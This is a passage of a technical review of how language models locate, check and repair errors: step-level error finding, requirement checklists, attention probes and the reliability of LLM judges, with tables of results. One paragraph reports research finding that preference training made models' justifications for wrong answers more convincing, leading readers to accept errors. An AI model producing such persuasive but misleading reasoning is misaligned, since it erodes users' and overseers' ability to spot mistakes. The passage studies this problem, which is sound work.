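| Model | Maths, first error found: whole check | Maths, first error found: tracing | Medicine, first error found: whole check | Medicine, first error found: tracing | Medicine, correct solutions passed: whole check | Medicine, correct solutions passed: tracing |
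|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 76.8 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 68.6 | 70.5 | 11.6 | 27.1 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 44.9 | 42.2 | 33.3 | 48.9 |

Three models located more errors with the tracing method, but in medicine they also rejected more correct solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 located no more errors with it but accepted more correct solutions. The method helped most when an error carried through many steps. On a number puzzle of adjustable size, it scored slightly lower than an ordinary step-by-step check on the smallest version (98.4 against 99.4) and much higher on the largest (56.5 against 46.6).

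All of these models judged solutions that the researchers gave them, so the results may not hold for a model's own errors.

### Thought-ICS: naming a step in one's own reasoning

The most detailed test of models on their own reasoning is Thought-ICS, by Samanta and colleagues (December 2026 version). Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, science and common sense, writing one step per paragraph. If the answer was wrong, the model was told so and asked for the number of the first faulty step. The software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from the remaining steps.

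In one example, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It used a wrong method in step 3 but identified step 4 as the first error, so it kept step 3 when it restarted and got another wrong answer. It then identified step 3 as the error, changed its method, and got the right answer, 7.

For comparison, each model received its solution as continuous text and had to quote the words where the error began. Between 17% and 67% of the locations had no errors before them, depending on the model, compared with 36% to 90% when the steps were numbered.

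Three Claude models, not human experts, supplied the reference location of each error. Samanta and colleagues used the step that at least two models chose, or the middle of the three steps if all differed. All three models agreed in 68% of cases. The rates therefore measure agreement with stronger models, which may miss some of the same errors.

An "error-free start" is also easier to achieve than an exact location, because naming any step before the first error leaves one too. A model that always named step 1 would score 100%. The larger models didn't do this, and the steps they named mostly clustered around the reference step.

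Much of the gap between the two formats comes from problems with quoting. The software couldn't use 26.9% of the locations in continuous text, compared with 0.8% of the step numbers. With continuous text, this was usually because it couldn't find the quoted words in the solution. Among solutions where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the error in 25% of cases with numbered steps and 30% without. Numbered steps are clearly more practical, but there is much weaker evidence that they help a model recognize its error. Both versions used the same initial solution, so this comparison can't show whether writing in separate steps makes errors easier to find.

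### Does knowing the place help with repair?

Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its own solutions. The software returned to that step, had the model generate alternatives until one differed from the original, and let the model finish from there. As a control, it did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

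| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Order from clues | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Giving the model the true location of the error roughly doubled the number of repairs on average, which is good evidence that it helps, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Restarting from a random step achieved between 29% and 59% of the gain, so some of the apparent repair comes from having another attempt.

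Right answers can become wrong, because some of them come from solutions that contain a mistake. For the swapped objects, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. By the formula above, a model with about 87% accuracy would break even. Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable locations and estimated that, for most of the puzzles, the gains outweigh the losses once about 60% to 70% of the locations are right. None of the models they prompted was that accurate overall, so they also tried training a small model to find mistakes.

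In the Thought-ICS experiments, restarts were 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the part of the solution that was kept had no errors as when it still contained one. This comparison is less controlled than the one with random locations, because it doesn't restart the same solution from both places. A hard problem may make the model more likely both to misplace the error and to fail at the repair.

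Models can get worse at repairing an answer when they are first given their own guess at the faulty step. When Li tested this, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, but that was a difference of only three repairs out of 30. Li didn't measure how accurate the guesses were. A wrong guess might lead the model to try to fix the wrong step when a fresh attempt would have succeeded.

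DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models but repaired the smallest share of its errors without help. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Li's explanation is plausible, but with only 30 errors, DeepSeek-Chat's repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

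There is also evidence that many repairs don't need a diagnosis. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that asking the model again, with a reliable checker to reject wrong answers, kept most of the benefit of more elaborate methods. However, detailed feedback clearly helped in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. Where the detail added little, the model was probably producing new candidates until one passed. That works if the checker is reliable and the model's attempts vary enough. It should work less well when a model repeats the same failure, as Vasileva's models did on prompts with several requirements.

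These findings don't really contradict each other. Knowing the true location of an error helps a model keep the good part of a long solution and discard the bad part. This helps less when starting over takes little work.

### Repair when the model also has to find the error

In most of the Thought-ICS experiments, the software already had information on which answers were wrong. Samanta and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers. Across all rounds, the models flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of the right ones.

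These averages cover repeated rounds of checking. Only flagged answers go on to the next round, so an answer that a model keeps rejecting is counted each time, which raises the measured recall and lowers the specificity. In the first round, the models flagged 55% of the wrong answers and passed 89% of the right ones. A user who asks once should expect something closer to these first-round figures, though they varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B flagged 88% of its wrong answers, while Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters flagged only 15%.

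The loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially correct ones wrong. If those rates applied to every model, the loop would improve accuracy only for models that started below about 73%.

A more careful check improved detection slightly. The model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answered them without seeing the solution, and then compared those answers with the solution. First-round recall rose from 55% to 59% with no loss of specificity.

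Samanta and colleagues then let each model see its own account of the error while revising its answer. This nearly doubled the improvement for the two GPT-OSS models, from 8.1 to 15.9 percentage points and from 12.0 to 22.2. For the smallest model, a gain of 3.1 points turned into a loss of 0.4. An account of the error therefore seems to help only models that are fairly good at recognizing their errors. But the GPT-OSS models had to write their solutions without their usual hidden reasoning, so part of their improvement may make up for that missing reasoning.

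The final version of Thought-ICS restarts from the named step, while a loop like Self-Refine rewrites the whole answer. For these two models, Thought-ICS was better by only 1.1 and 2.4 points, differences that could be due to chance. It had a clear lead, of 3.7 points, on only two of the eight models. In a fully automatic loop, detecting the error seems to matter more than knowing where to restart.

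### Do critiques help a human reader?

A critique could be useful to a person even if the model can't repair the error. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight critiques from a model. When the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in the summary, readers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. When the same model wrote both the summary and the critiques, readers found flaws in 78% of the summaries with critiques and 54% without.

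The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the readers' criticisms valid when readers had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so readers weren't simply accepting the model's suggestions. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which a search for a wrong step can overlook.

However, unless someone asks for a critique, most models attach a justification for why their answer is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether such justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, a quality they call error verifiability.

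In a small experiment, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, so seeing the reasoning may not have made them less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped.

For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three models as readers. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader judged it correctly without the justification. They then measured how often the reader was correct with the justification in each group, and averaged the four rates:

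v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, so v is 0.5. If the justifications always led the reader to the correct judgement, v would be 1.

Across seven models and five tests, the more accurate models tended to have lower values of v, mainly because readers had more trouble with their wrong answers. Training on human preferences seemed to contribute. Zhu and colleagues looked at Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, and at wrong answers to school maths problems that readers had accepted when shown no justification. The model's justifications led readers to reject 72% of these answers before the training but only 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and convincing.

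Adding new information helped, but rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help, and neither did making the least confident ones sound uncertain. In maths, comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out the disagreements raised v by 0.02 to 0.08. That method had no consistent effect on factual questions, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised v by 0.03 to 0.09.

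## How can an answer be checked against each requirement?

A model that writes a critique chooses which flaws to mention. If the critique doesn't mention a requirement, the reader can't tell whether the answer meets it or the model never checked. In a requirement-by-requirement check, a person or, often, the model itself first lists the question's requirements and then asks about them separately, so the model has to consider each one. Balepur and colleagues developed an early version in 2023 and named it answer-based claim decomposition.

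### From a question to a list of claims

The method treats the answer as an unknown, X, and lists what must be true of X. The list depends only on the question, so it includes requirements that the proposed answer does not address. In one example from the prompt, the question is which band has a song with the words "just when the boat is sinking" and "a little light is blinking".

The model first identifies what kind of thing X is and writes claims in which X is the only unknown. It then finds the claims that must be about the same song. Finally, it labels that song S and uses the label in those claims.

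| Claims before linking | Claims after linking |
|---|---|
| X is a band | X is a band |
| X has a song | X has a song called S |
| X has a song with the words about the boat | X's song S has the words about the boat |
| X has a song with the words about the light | X's song S has the words about the light |

A band that sang about the boat in one song and the light in another would pass every claim on the left but fail the list on the right, because no single song has both lines.

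Next, the model answers the question and also names everything else that has a label, in this case the song. Software puts the names into the claims and sends each claim to the model in a separate request that begins "True or False:". A short program looks for "true" or "false" in the reply and counts a reply with neither as "don't know". The program also needed a special rule to count replies as "true" when they began with "False" but then repeated the claim as a fact.

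A drawback of linking is that if the model names the right band but the wrong song, the claims about the song are false even though the answer to the question is right.

The result is the share of claims that the model judged true:

share = (claims 2 to n judged true) ÷ (n − 1)

The formula leaves out the first claim, such as "X is a band", because the model almost always judged it true.

### The actress in *Chaplin*

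One question is which American actress, born on December 4, 1964, stars in the 1992 film *Chaplin*. Marisa Tomei fits the description. GPT-3.5 answered "Robert Downey Jr.", who plays the title role, and then judged three claims about him.

| Claim about Robert Downey Jr. | GPT-3.5's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He is an American actress | False | False |
| He was born on December 4, 1964 | True | False |
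| He stars in *Chaplin* | True | True |

The first verdict identifies a requirement that the answer misses, which a plain "incorrect" would not have done. The third suggests why the model chose Downey. Balepur and colleagues think it was probably because he stars in the film. But the second verdict is a false pass, so a user who trusted the list would believe that the answer missed one requirement when it missed two.

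GPT-3.5 did have the right date. When the researchers asked it directly when Downey was born, it replied April 4, 1965.

The answer scores 2/3 if all three claims count. However, the claim about the actress comes first on the printed list. If the actress claim is the one about what kind of thing X is, the formula leaves out the only claim the model rejected, and this wrong answer gets a perfect score.

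### Results for GPT-3.5

Balepur and colleagues tested the method on 700 questions. Some came from TriviaQA, and others from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They also built a harder set, ObscureQA, from American college quiz competitions. Each competition question is a series of clues that get easier, and they kept only the most obscure one.

The answers were judged by hand because automatic comparison was too strict. One question asked for a film that Zene Baker edited and Evan Goldberg co-directed. The expected answer was *The Interview*, but GPT-3.5 answered *This Is the End*, which also meets both requirements.

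| Questions | Answers that were right | Claims judged true, right answers | Claims judged true, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 75% | 0.887 | 0.581 |
| HotpotQA, easy | 52% | 0.769 | 0.546 |
| HotpotQA, medium | 42% | 0.765 | 0.484 |
| ObscureQA | 26% | 0.613 | 0.494 |

Right answers had a higher share than wrong ones on all four sets. Every difference was statistically significant, though only narrowly on ObscureQA (p = 0.038), so GPT-3.5 had some ability to judge its answers this way.

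A right answer meets every requirement, so a perfect checker would give it a share of 1. Right answers on ObscureQA averaged only 0.613. Since no share can be below zero, at most 61% of them can have had a share of 1, and a user who accepted only those would have rejected at least 39% of the right answers. Some of these rejections may come from a wrong name for a linked song or character.

Another test took 86 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly and checked the true answer against the same claims. The true answer had the higher share in 14 cases and the model's wrong answer in 16. The other 56 were ties, which are common when there are only a few claims. GPT-3.5 often detected that its answer was wrong, but there was little sign that it would have rated the right one higher.

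The paper gives two examples of checking claims separately, and in both of them the single verdict was already "False". It doesn't measure whether separate claims detect wrong answers better than a single verdict, which would require scoring the same answers both ways and comparing, for example, the two AUROC values. In one of the examples, ChatGPT had to name a novel in which a character wonders whether her boyfriend Ryk wants to marry her, and it answered *The Secret History*, with Camilla as the character. Checking the claims separately showed that the novel has a Camilla but no such boyfriend. The verdicts were right, but the explanation wrongly treated Charles and Henry as two names for one boyfriend. Charles is Camilla's twin brother, and Henry is a different character.

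### Five kinds of error

Balepur and colleagues describe five common types of error. The contradiction over Downey's birthday is an example of inconsistency, where the model's verdict on a claim conflicts with its answer to a direct question.

When the model writes the claims, it can use the wrong tense or ambiguous wording. One claim was that Vienna "has" a bishop named Melchior Klesl, who held the office centuries ago. GPT-3.5 rejected it because someone else is in charge now, but accepted it when "has" was changed to "had". Another claim was that the United Arab Emirates has "one tower" named Burj Al Arab. GPT-3.5 rejected it because it interpreted it as meaning that the country has only one tower.

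Reasoning errors occur when a claim follows from several facts that the model doesn't combine. For example, GPT-3.5 denied that Bishop Jordan was responsible for converting Poland to Christianity, even though the conversion began with the baptism of the ruler Mieszko I, and Jordan had come to baptize him.

The last type is the false assumption. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that Quoyle, a character in *The Shipping News*, reveals his sheltered life by saying that there were "no immigrants" in the United States when he was a child, but it rejected the shorter claim that he says this. The longer claim combined what he said with what it reveals about him, and the model judged only the second part. Splitting claims further would help, but it adds verdicts, each of which can be wrong.

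### Open questions, asked without the draft

The Downey example suggests asking when he was born instead of whether he was born on a certain date. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method around such open questions. The model writes a draft, plans questions that test the facts in it, answers them, and uses the answers to write a final version.

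In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When it is then asked where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston, so both names must be removed from the list.

A model tends to repeat the errors in its draft when the draft is in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore used Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023, to compare versions that differ in what text the model is given while it answers the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct names in two kinds of list and the percentage of facts in biographies that an automatic fact-checker supported.

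| Version | What the model sees while answering | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | Draft and all questions | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | All questions, no draft | 36 | 21 | |
| Factored | One question, no draft | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, then compared | One question, no draft; a later request compares the reply with the draft | | | 71.4 |

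Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. Also hiding the other questions made little difference on the lists, where each test had only about 55 questions. The largest gain on biographies came from a separate request to compare each reply with the draft, which the other versions leave to the final rewrite.

The lists became more accurate largely by becoming shorter. In lists of people by birthplace, the average draft had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. After the two-step version, the average list had 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones. The checks removed about three quarters of the errors and about a third of the correct names.

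About 17% of the names in these drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Listing people born in a city is harder than recalling where one person was born, so the two rates don't directly compare writing with checking. They suggest, though, that many errors in the drafts didn't come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Separate questions can catch these errors, but not falsehoods the model has learned.

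Open questions worked slightly better than yes/no questions. On the Wikipedia categories, 22% of the final names were right with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In informal tests, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true, as GPT-3.5 did with Downey's birthday. Many requirements can be checked with an open question, such as how many sentences a text has, but some, such as a polite tone, are harder to phrase as one.

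However, these questions test what the draft says. If someone asks for a hotel that takes dogs and the draft never mentions dogs, there is no statement about dogs to test. The model may still add a question about them, since it also sees the original request when it plans its questions, but the method doesn't ensure it. A list of requirements drawn from the request would include dogs whether or not the draft mentions them.

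A later variant, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers each question from retrieved documents instead of the model's memory. Each reply gets a confidence score. If the score is too low, the software retrieves more documents and the model answers again. Claims that still can't be verified are flagged so the user knows which parts of the answer to look up.

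### Lists drawn from an instruction

Many requests ask for a piece of writing instead of a fact, but their requirements can still be checked separately. For *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts split 500 such instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the main points. An answer is "yes" only if the requirement is fully met, so if one of the ten reviews has two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no".

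Such lists seem to help people agree. Qin and colleagues had three experts judge answers to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the lists of yes/no questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the experts' agreement about which of two models had done better was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the lists. The experts had already seen every answer by the time they used the lists, which may have helped. Agreement also doesn't prove that the judgements are right, since people may agree more only because the list leaves out what they would have disagreed about.

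A model can also write the list of requirements. For *XIFBench*, a test of instruction-following in six languages, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the lists, and people then checked a sample. Each requirement had to appear explicitly in the instruction and cover a single aspect, and the list had to include everything the instruction stated.

It can be hard to make each check cover a single aspect, because splitting a sentence can change its meaning. *SatIR* (2026), a system that matches patients to clinical trials, avoids splits that alter what a "not", an "or" or a qualification applies to. For example, a request for a hotel with a pool or a gym sets one requirement. If it were split in two, a hotel with only a pool would fail the gym requirement. Similarly, separating "no smoking rooms" from "on the lower floors" would extend the ban to every floor.

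Some instructions also contain steps or conditions. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) separates tasks that follow one another from tasks in which the model must choose a branch. If the instruction is to translate a text if it is in French and summarize it otherwise, a checker should ask only about the branch that applies. A checker using a flat list of requirements would fail a perfect translation because it isn't a summary.

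Lists may also be incomplete. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways for a model to write a checklist. The model either sees only the instruction or first sees several answers of varying quality and lists all the ways they might fail. The researchers rated lists for 50 instructions by hand. The lists based on sample answers did better at covering one aspect per item (90% against 68%) and at covering everything important (82% against 74%). The researchers preferred them overall in 56% of cases and the direct lists in 38%. GPT-4o's ratings for 500 instructions also favored the lists based on sample answers, but were slightly lower for their completeness (65% against 69%).

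Even a list that covers every stated requirement can leave out what the user takes for granted. When the researchers used their lists to train a model, it sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. They then added the same item to every list to check whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

### Who answers each question

Language models are poor at judging requirements that involve counting, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. A short program can check these reliably. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check requirements such as word limits and keywords, and a model to judge qualities such as politeness.

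At the hardest of four levels, 68.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers met every requirement that a model judged, but only 20% met every requirement that a program checked. The countable requirements that the program checked may have been harder to meet, or there may have been more of them. The model may also have judged the others too leniently. The figures don't show which of these explanations is right, but they are a reason to use a program wherever one can do the checking.

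The checklist paper uses programs more cautiously. Where a program applies, the paper averages its result, either 0 or 100, with a model's score. If the program finds only two Rs and gives 0, but the model gives 90, the item still gets 45.

Another choice is whether the model should see its earlier verdicts. Qin and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4 one after another in a single conversation. This can help when requirements depend on each other. For example, if the model has already found that an answer has no summary, it can use that verdict when checking whether the summary has two sentences. But an early mistake can carry over to later verdicts. *ImReq* (2026), a tool that reviews written software requirements, sends nine separate requests at once, one for each quality of a good requirement. Each request contains only the rule for that quality, and a "fail" comes with a written reason.

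*ImReq* also has a third verdict, "undetermined", which it gives when it lacks the project documents needed to judge a quality. Three of the nine qualities, including whether a requirement is feasible, depend on these documents.

### Turning the verdicts back into one number

Most of these systems combine the verdicts for each requirement into a single score, which hides the failed requirement again. An answer that meets three of four requirements is still wrong, but its share of requirements judged as met is 0.75. On HotpotQA, this share averaged about 0.77 for GPT-3.5's right answers, so 0.75 could equally belong to a right answer with one requirement wrongly marked as failed.

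The average share of requirements met can hide how often an answer misses at least one. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o met 93.6% of the requirements in English, but met all of them in only 76.9% of its answers. For Llama 3.1-70B in Hindi, the figures were 80.9% and 42.7%. Guo and colleagues likewise count an answer as successful only if it meets every requirement, but they use the average as a training signal because it gives credit for partial progress.

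Balepur and colleagues gave every claim the same weight and suggested that some might matter more than others. The checklist paper has a model give each item a weight from 0 to 100. In *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025), the weight depends on the type of requirement. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory. Quantities and qualifiers are important, and everything else, including exclusions, is optional. If each type has a fixed weight, the score is

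score = 10 × (total weight of the requirements met) ÷ (total weight of all requirements)

A score of 9 or more counts as strong adherence.

In one example, GPT-4o was asked to list three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world. Its list includes Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues found that models often give an answer despite noting such a mismatch, especially when the answer is a famous person. They treat the Magellan answer as factually accurate except that he wasn't from Spain. But Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition got home, so a strict checker might also decide that he didn't sail around the world.

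Weighting requirements by type can give a high score to an answer that breaks an important condition. Another of their questions asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Suppose mandatory, important and optional requirements have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Three requirements are mandatory: the answer must be a list, the people on it must be European explorers, and they must be from before the 18th century (3 × 3 = 9). The number of explorers and the voyage around the world are important (2 × 2 = 4), and the exclusion of people born in England or Portugal is optional (1). A list that fails only because it includes someone born in Portugal scores 10 × 13/14 ≈ 9.3, which counts as strong adherence, even though the person who asked probably wouldn't consider that condition optional.

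Hao and colleagues compared their score with human grades on 1,000 answers. Its mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 when a model rated the whole answer from 1 to 10, so the typical errors were about 0.7 and 2.2 points. But the human graders also worked through the separate requirements and calculated the same weighted score, which gave the method an advantage. The comparison therefore shows that a model can apply this scheme much as people do, but not that the scheme measures what users care about.

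Weighting the requirements makes sense for ranking imperfect answers, because a hotel without a lift may be a better choice than one that refuses dogs. But an answer is correct only if it meets every real requirement.

### Attention as a signal

All of these methods ask the model, or another program, about each requirement. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's internal calculations while it answers to predict whether the answer meets a requirement.

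Before a language model writes a token, many small units called heads each give every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next one. Llama-2 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers. When the model names a book "written by Ernest Hemingway" and published in certain years, researchers can measure the weights on the author's name and on the years separately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that Llama-2 models tended to put more weight on the words stating a requirement when their answers were right.

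Their method, SAT Probe, turns this into a probability for each requirement k:

pₖ = σ(w · Aₖ + b)

Aₖ is the list of attention weights on the words of requirement k, with one number per head (5,120 heads in the 70B model). If the requirement has several tokens, the method uses each head's largest weight across them. It learns w and b from answers already known to meet or miss the requirement. Multiplying the probabilities for all requirements gives a confidence in the whole answer.

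The table shows the results for Llama-2 70B on questions with two requirements each.

| Question | Requirement | Answers that met it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a book | By a given author | 32% | 0.85 |
| Name a book | Published in given years | 16% | 0.82 |
| Name a Nobel laureate | Won a Nobel Prize | 74% | 0.60 |
| Name a Nobel laureate | Born in a given city | 16% | 0.72 |
| Find a word | Starts with a given letter | 85% | 0.88 |
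| Find a word | Ends with a given letter | 32% | 0.75 |

Across three sizes of Llama-2, AUROC for a single requirement ranged from 0.60 to 0.93. The probability of the answer's text can't distinguish between requirements. For whole answers, the 70B model's probability did better than SAT Probe on the Nobel questions (0.75 against 0.71) but worse on books (0.76 against 0.84) and words (0.66 against 0.77).

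The method needs no second pass through the model, and on the smaller models it could predict many failures halfway through the calculation. But it uses the attention weights from just before the answer begins, so, like P(IK), it predicts whether the model will succeed and doesn't examine the answer the model then writes. In questions about basketball players, attention also correlated with how well known the player was, at about 0.66. A low value for "written by" may therefore mean that the author is obscure, and a model is more likely to get obscure authors wrong.

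SAT Probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial providers generally don't give. Someone has to mark the words that express each requirement and collect labelled answers for training. The tests used short answers with one or two requirements. A word limit on a long text would be harder to check, because a model can attend closely to the limit at the start and still exceed it several paragraphs later.

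## Are the separate verdicts more trustworthy than the single one?

Separate verdicts give a user more information than a single one, but only if they are right. The cleanest test would be to have a model judge the same answers twice, once as a whole and once part by part, and compare the results with human labels. Few studies do this, and most of those that do test models on answers that another model wrote.

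### How accurate are verdicts on one requirement?

MCJudgeBench (May 2026) tests these verdicts in the most detail. Lee and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, respond to 141 instructions, because stronger models fail too few requirements to make a useful test. People labelled each of the 653 requirements as met, partly met or failed.

Seven models then acted as judges. Four ran both with and without written reasoning, giving eleven settings in total. Each judge received the instruction, the answer and the whole list of requirements in one request, and had to label every requirement "yes", "partial" or "no". The last three columns show the percentage of labels that changed when the judge repeated the task, when the researchers rearranged the prompt, and when they reworded the answer without affecting any requirement.

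| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Repeats | New prompt | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
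| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Always "yes" | | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers met most of the requirements, so always saying "yes" gives an accuracy of 0.850. Only three of the eleven settings beat that, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got just five more labels right. On macro-F1, every judge did better than always saying "yes".

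Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the best macro-F1, but it was less accurate than always saying "yes". The met requirements it marked down must therefore outnumber the failed or partly met ones it labelled correctly (by 14, from the figures above). Most judges also labelled partly met requirements "yes" more often than "partial", which is a false pass for anyone who needs the requirement met in full.

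The average answer has 4.63 requirements, so if errors were independent, a judge with an accuracy of 0.858 would get every label right on about half of the answers. None of the judges wrote the answers, so the test doesn't measure self-evaluation. Qwen3.5-4B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote them, which may have helped its score.

Newer judges don't do obviously better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are among their makers' cheaper models. Judging one requirement at a time, the models were right 76% to 79% of the time on chemistry answers and 70% to 80% on chatbots' replies to health questions. If each of five verdicts had an 80% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about a third of the time.

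Accuracy can be much higher when a requirement is clear-cut. Madmoni, Zait and colleagues had eight models check numerical requirements in meal plans, daily schedules and workouts, such as at least 150 grams of protein a day (*The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, 2024). GPT-4o was right in 97% of the 405 cases, and the other seven models in 68% to 91%. Those seven were all less accurate when the requirement was not met. The researchers suspect that the plans' headings misled them, for example when a plan that exceeded its calorie limit was headed "Here is a 2000 calorie meal plan".

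The same judge can also assess one requirement well and another poorly. In an *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 0.70 for brevity but 0.14 for verbosity. An overall score hides this difference, but someone who knows about it can use a word-counting program to detect overlong answers instead.

### Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?

For the repeat figures in the table, Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling and counted the requirements whose label changed between runs. The share ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Reasoning improved macro-F1 in all four models tested with and without it, but made three of them less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 2.9% to 14.1% with reasoning.

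Some labels also changed when the researchers reversed the list of requirements, reformatted it, or rearranged the sections of the prompt, none of which should matter. These edits usually corrected errors about as often as they introduced them, so the label changes look like noise around uncertain judgements.

Taking the most common label over several runs should remove some of this noise, but not errors the judge makes every time. Stability isn't evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always outputs "yes" is perfectly stable.

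### The same answers judged both ways

*VERDI* (2026), by Qi, Dantsev and Sun of the job site Indeed, compares a single overall question with a series of sub-checks. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, checked model-written texts about job applicants and vacancies. The overall question might be whether the claims about an applicant are accurate. The prompt with sub-checks tells the judge to list the claims, look for each one in the applicant's résumé, and answer "yes" only if it finds them all. Both methods take one request. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched human labels, with about 476 texts per question.

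| Question | Single question | Sub-checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make claims about the applicant? | 96.2 | 98.7 | +2.5 |
| Are those claims accurate? | 80.5 | 88.1 | +7.6 |
| Are the skills it mentions relevant? | 79.2 | 89.2 | +10.0 |
| Does it avoid overpromising? | 95.8 | 96.0 | +0.2 |
| Are the job details accurate? | 95.6 | 82.1 | −13.5 |
| Is it logically plausible? | 100 | 91.4 | −8.6 |

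Qi and colleagues present the first four rows as the gain from sub-checks. They attribute the two drops to outdated labels, because the sub-checks applied stricter standards than the people who labelled the texts. A later review confirmed 67 outdated labels, but the two drops amount to about 105 extra disagreements, so outdated labels may not explain all of them. With the labels as they stand, the average change over all six questions is −0.3 points.

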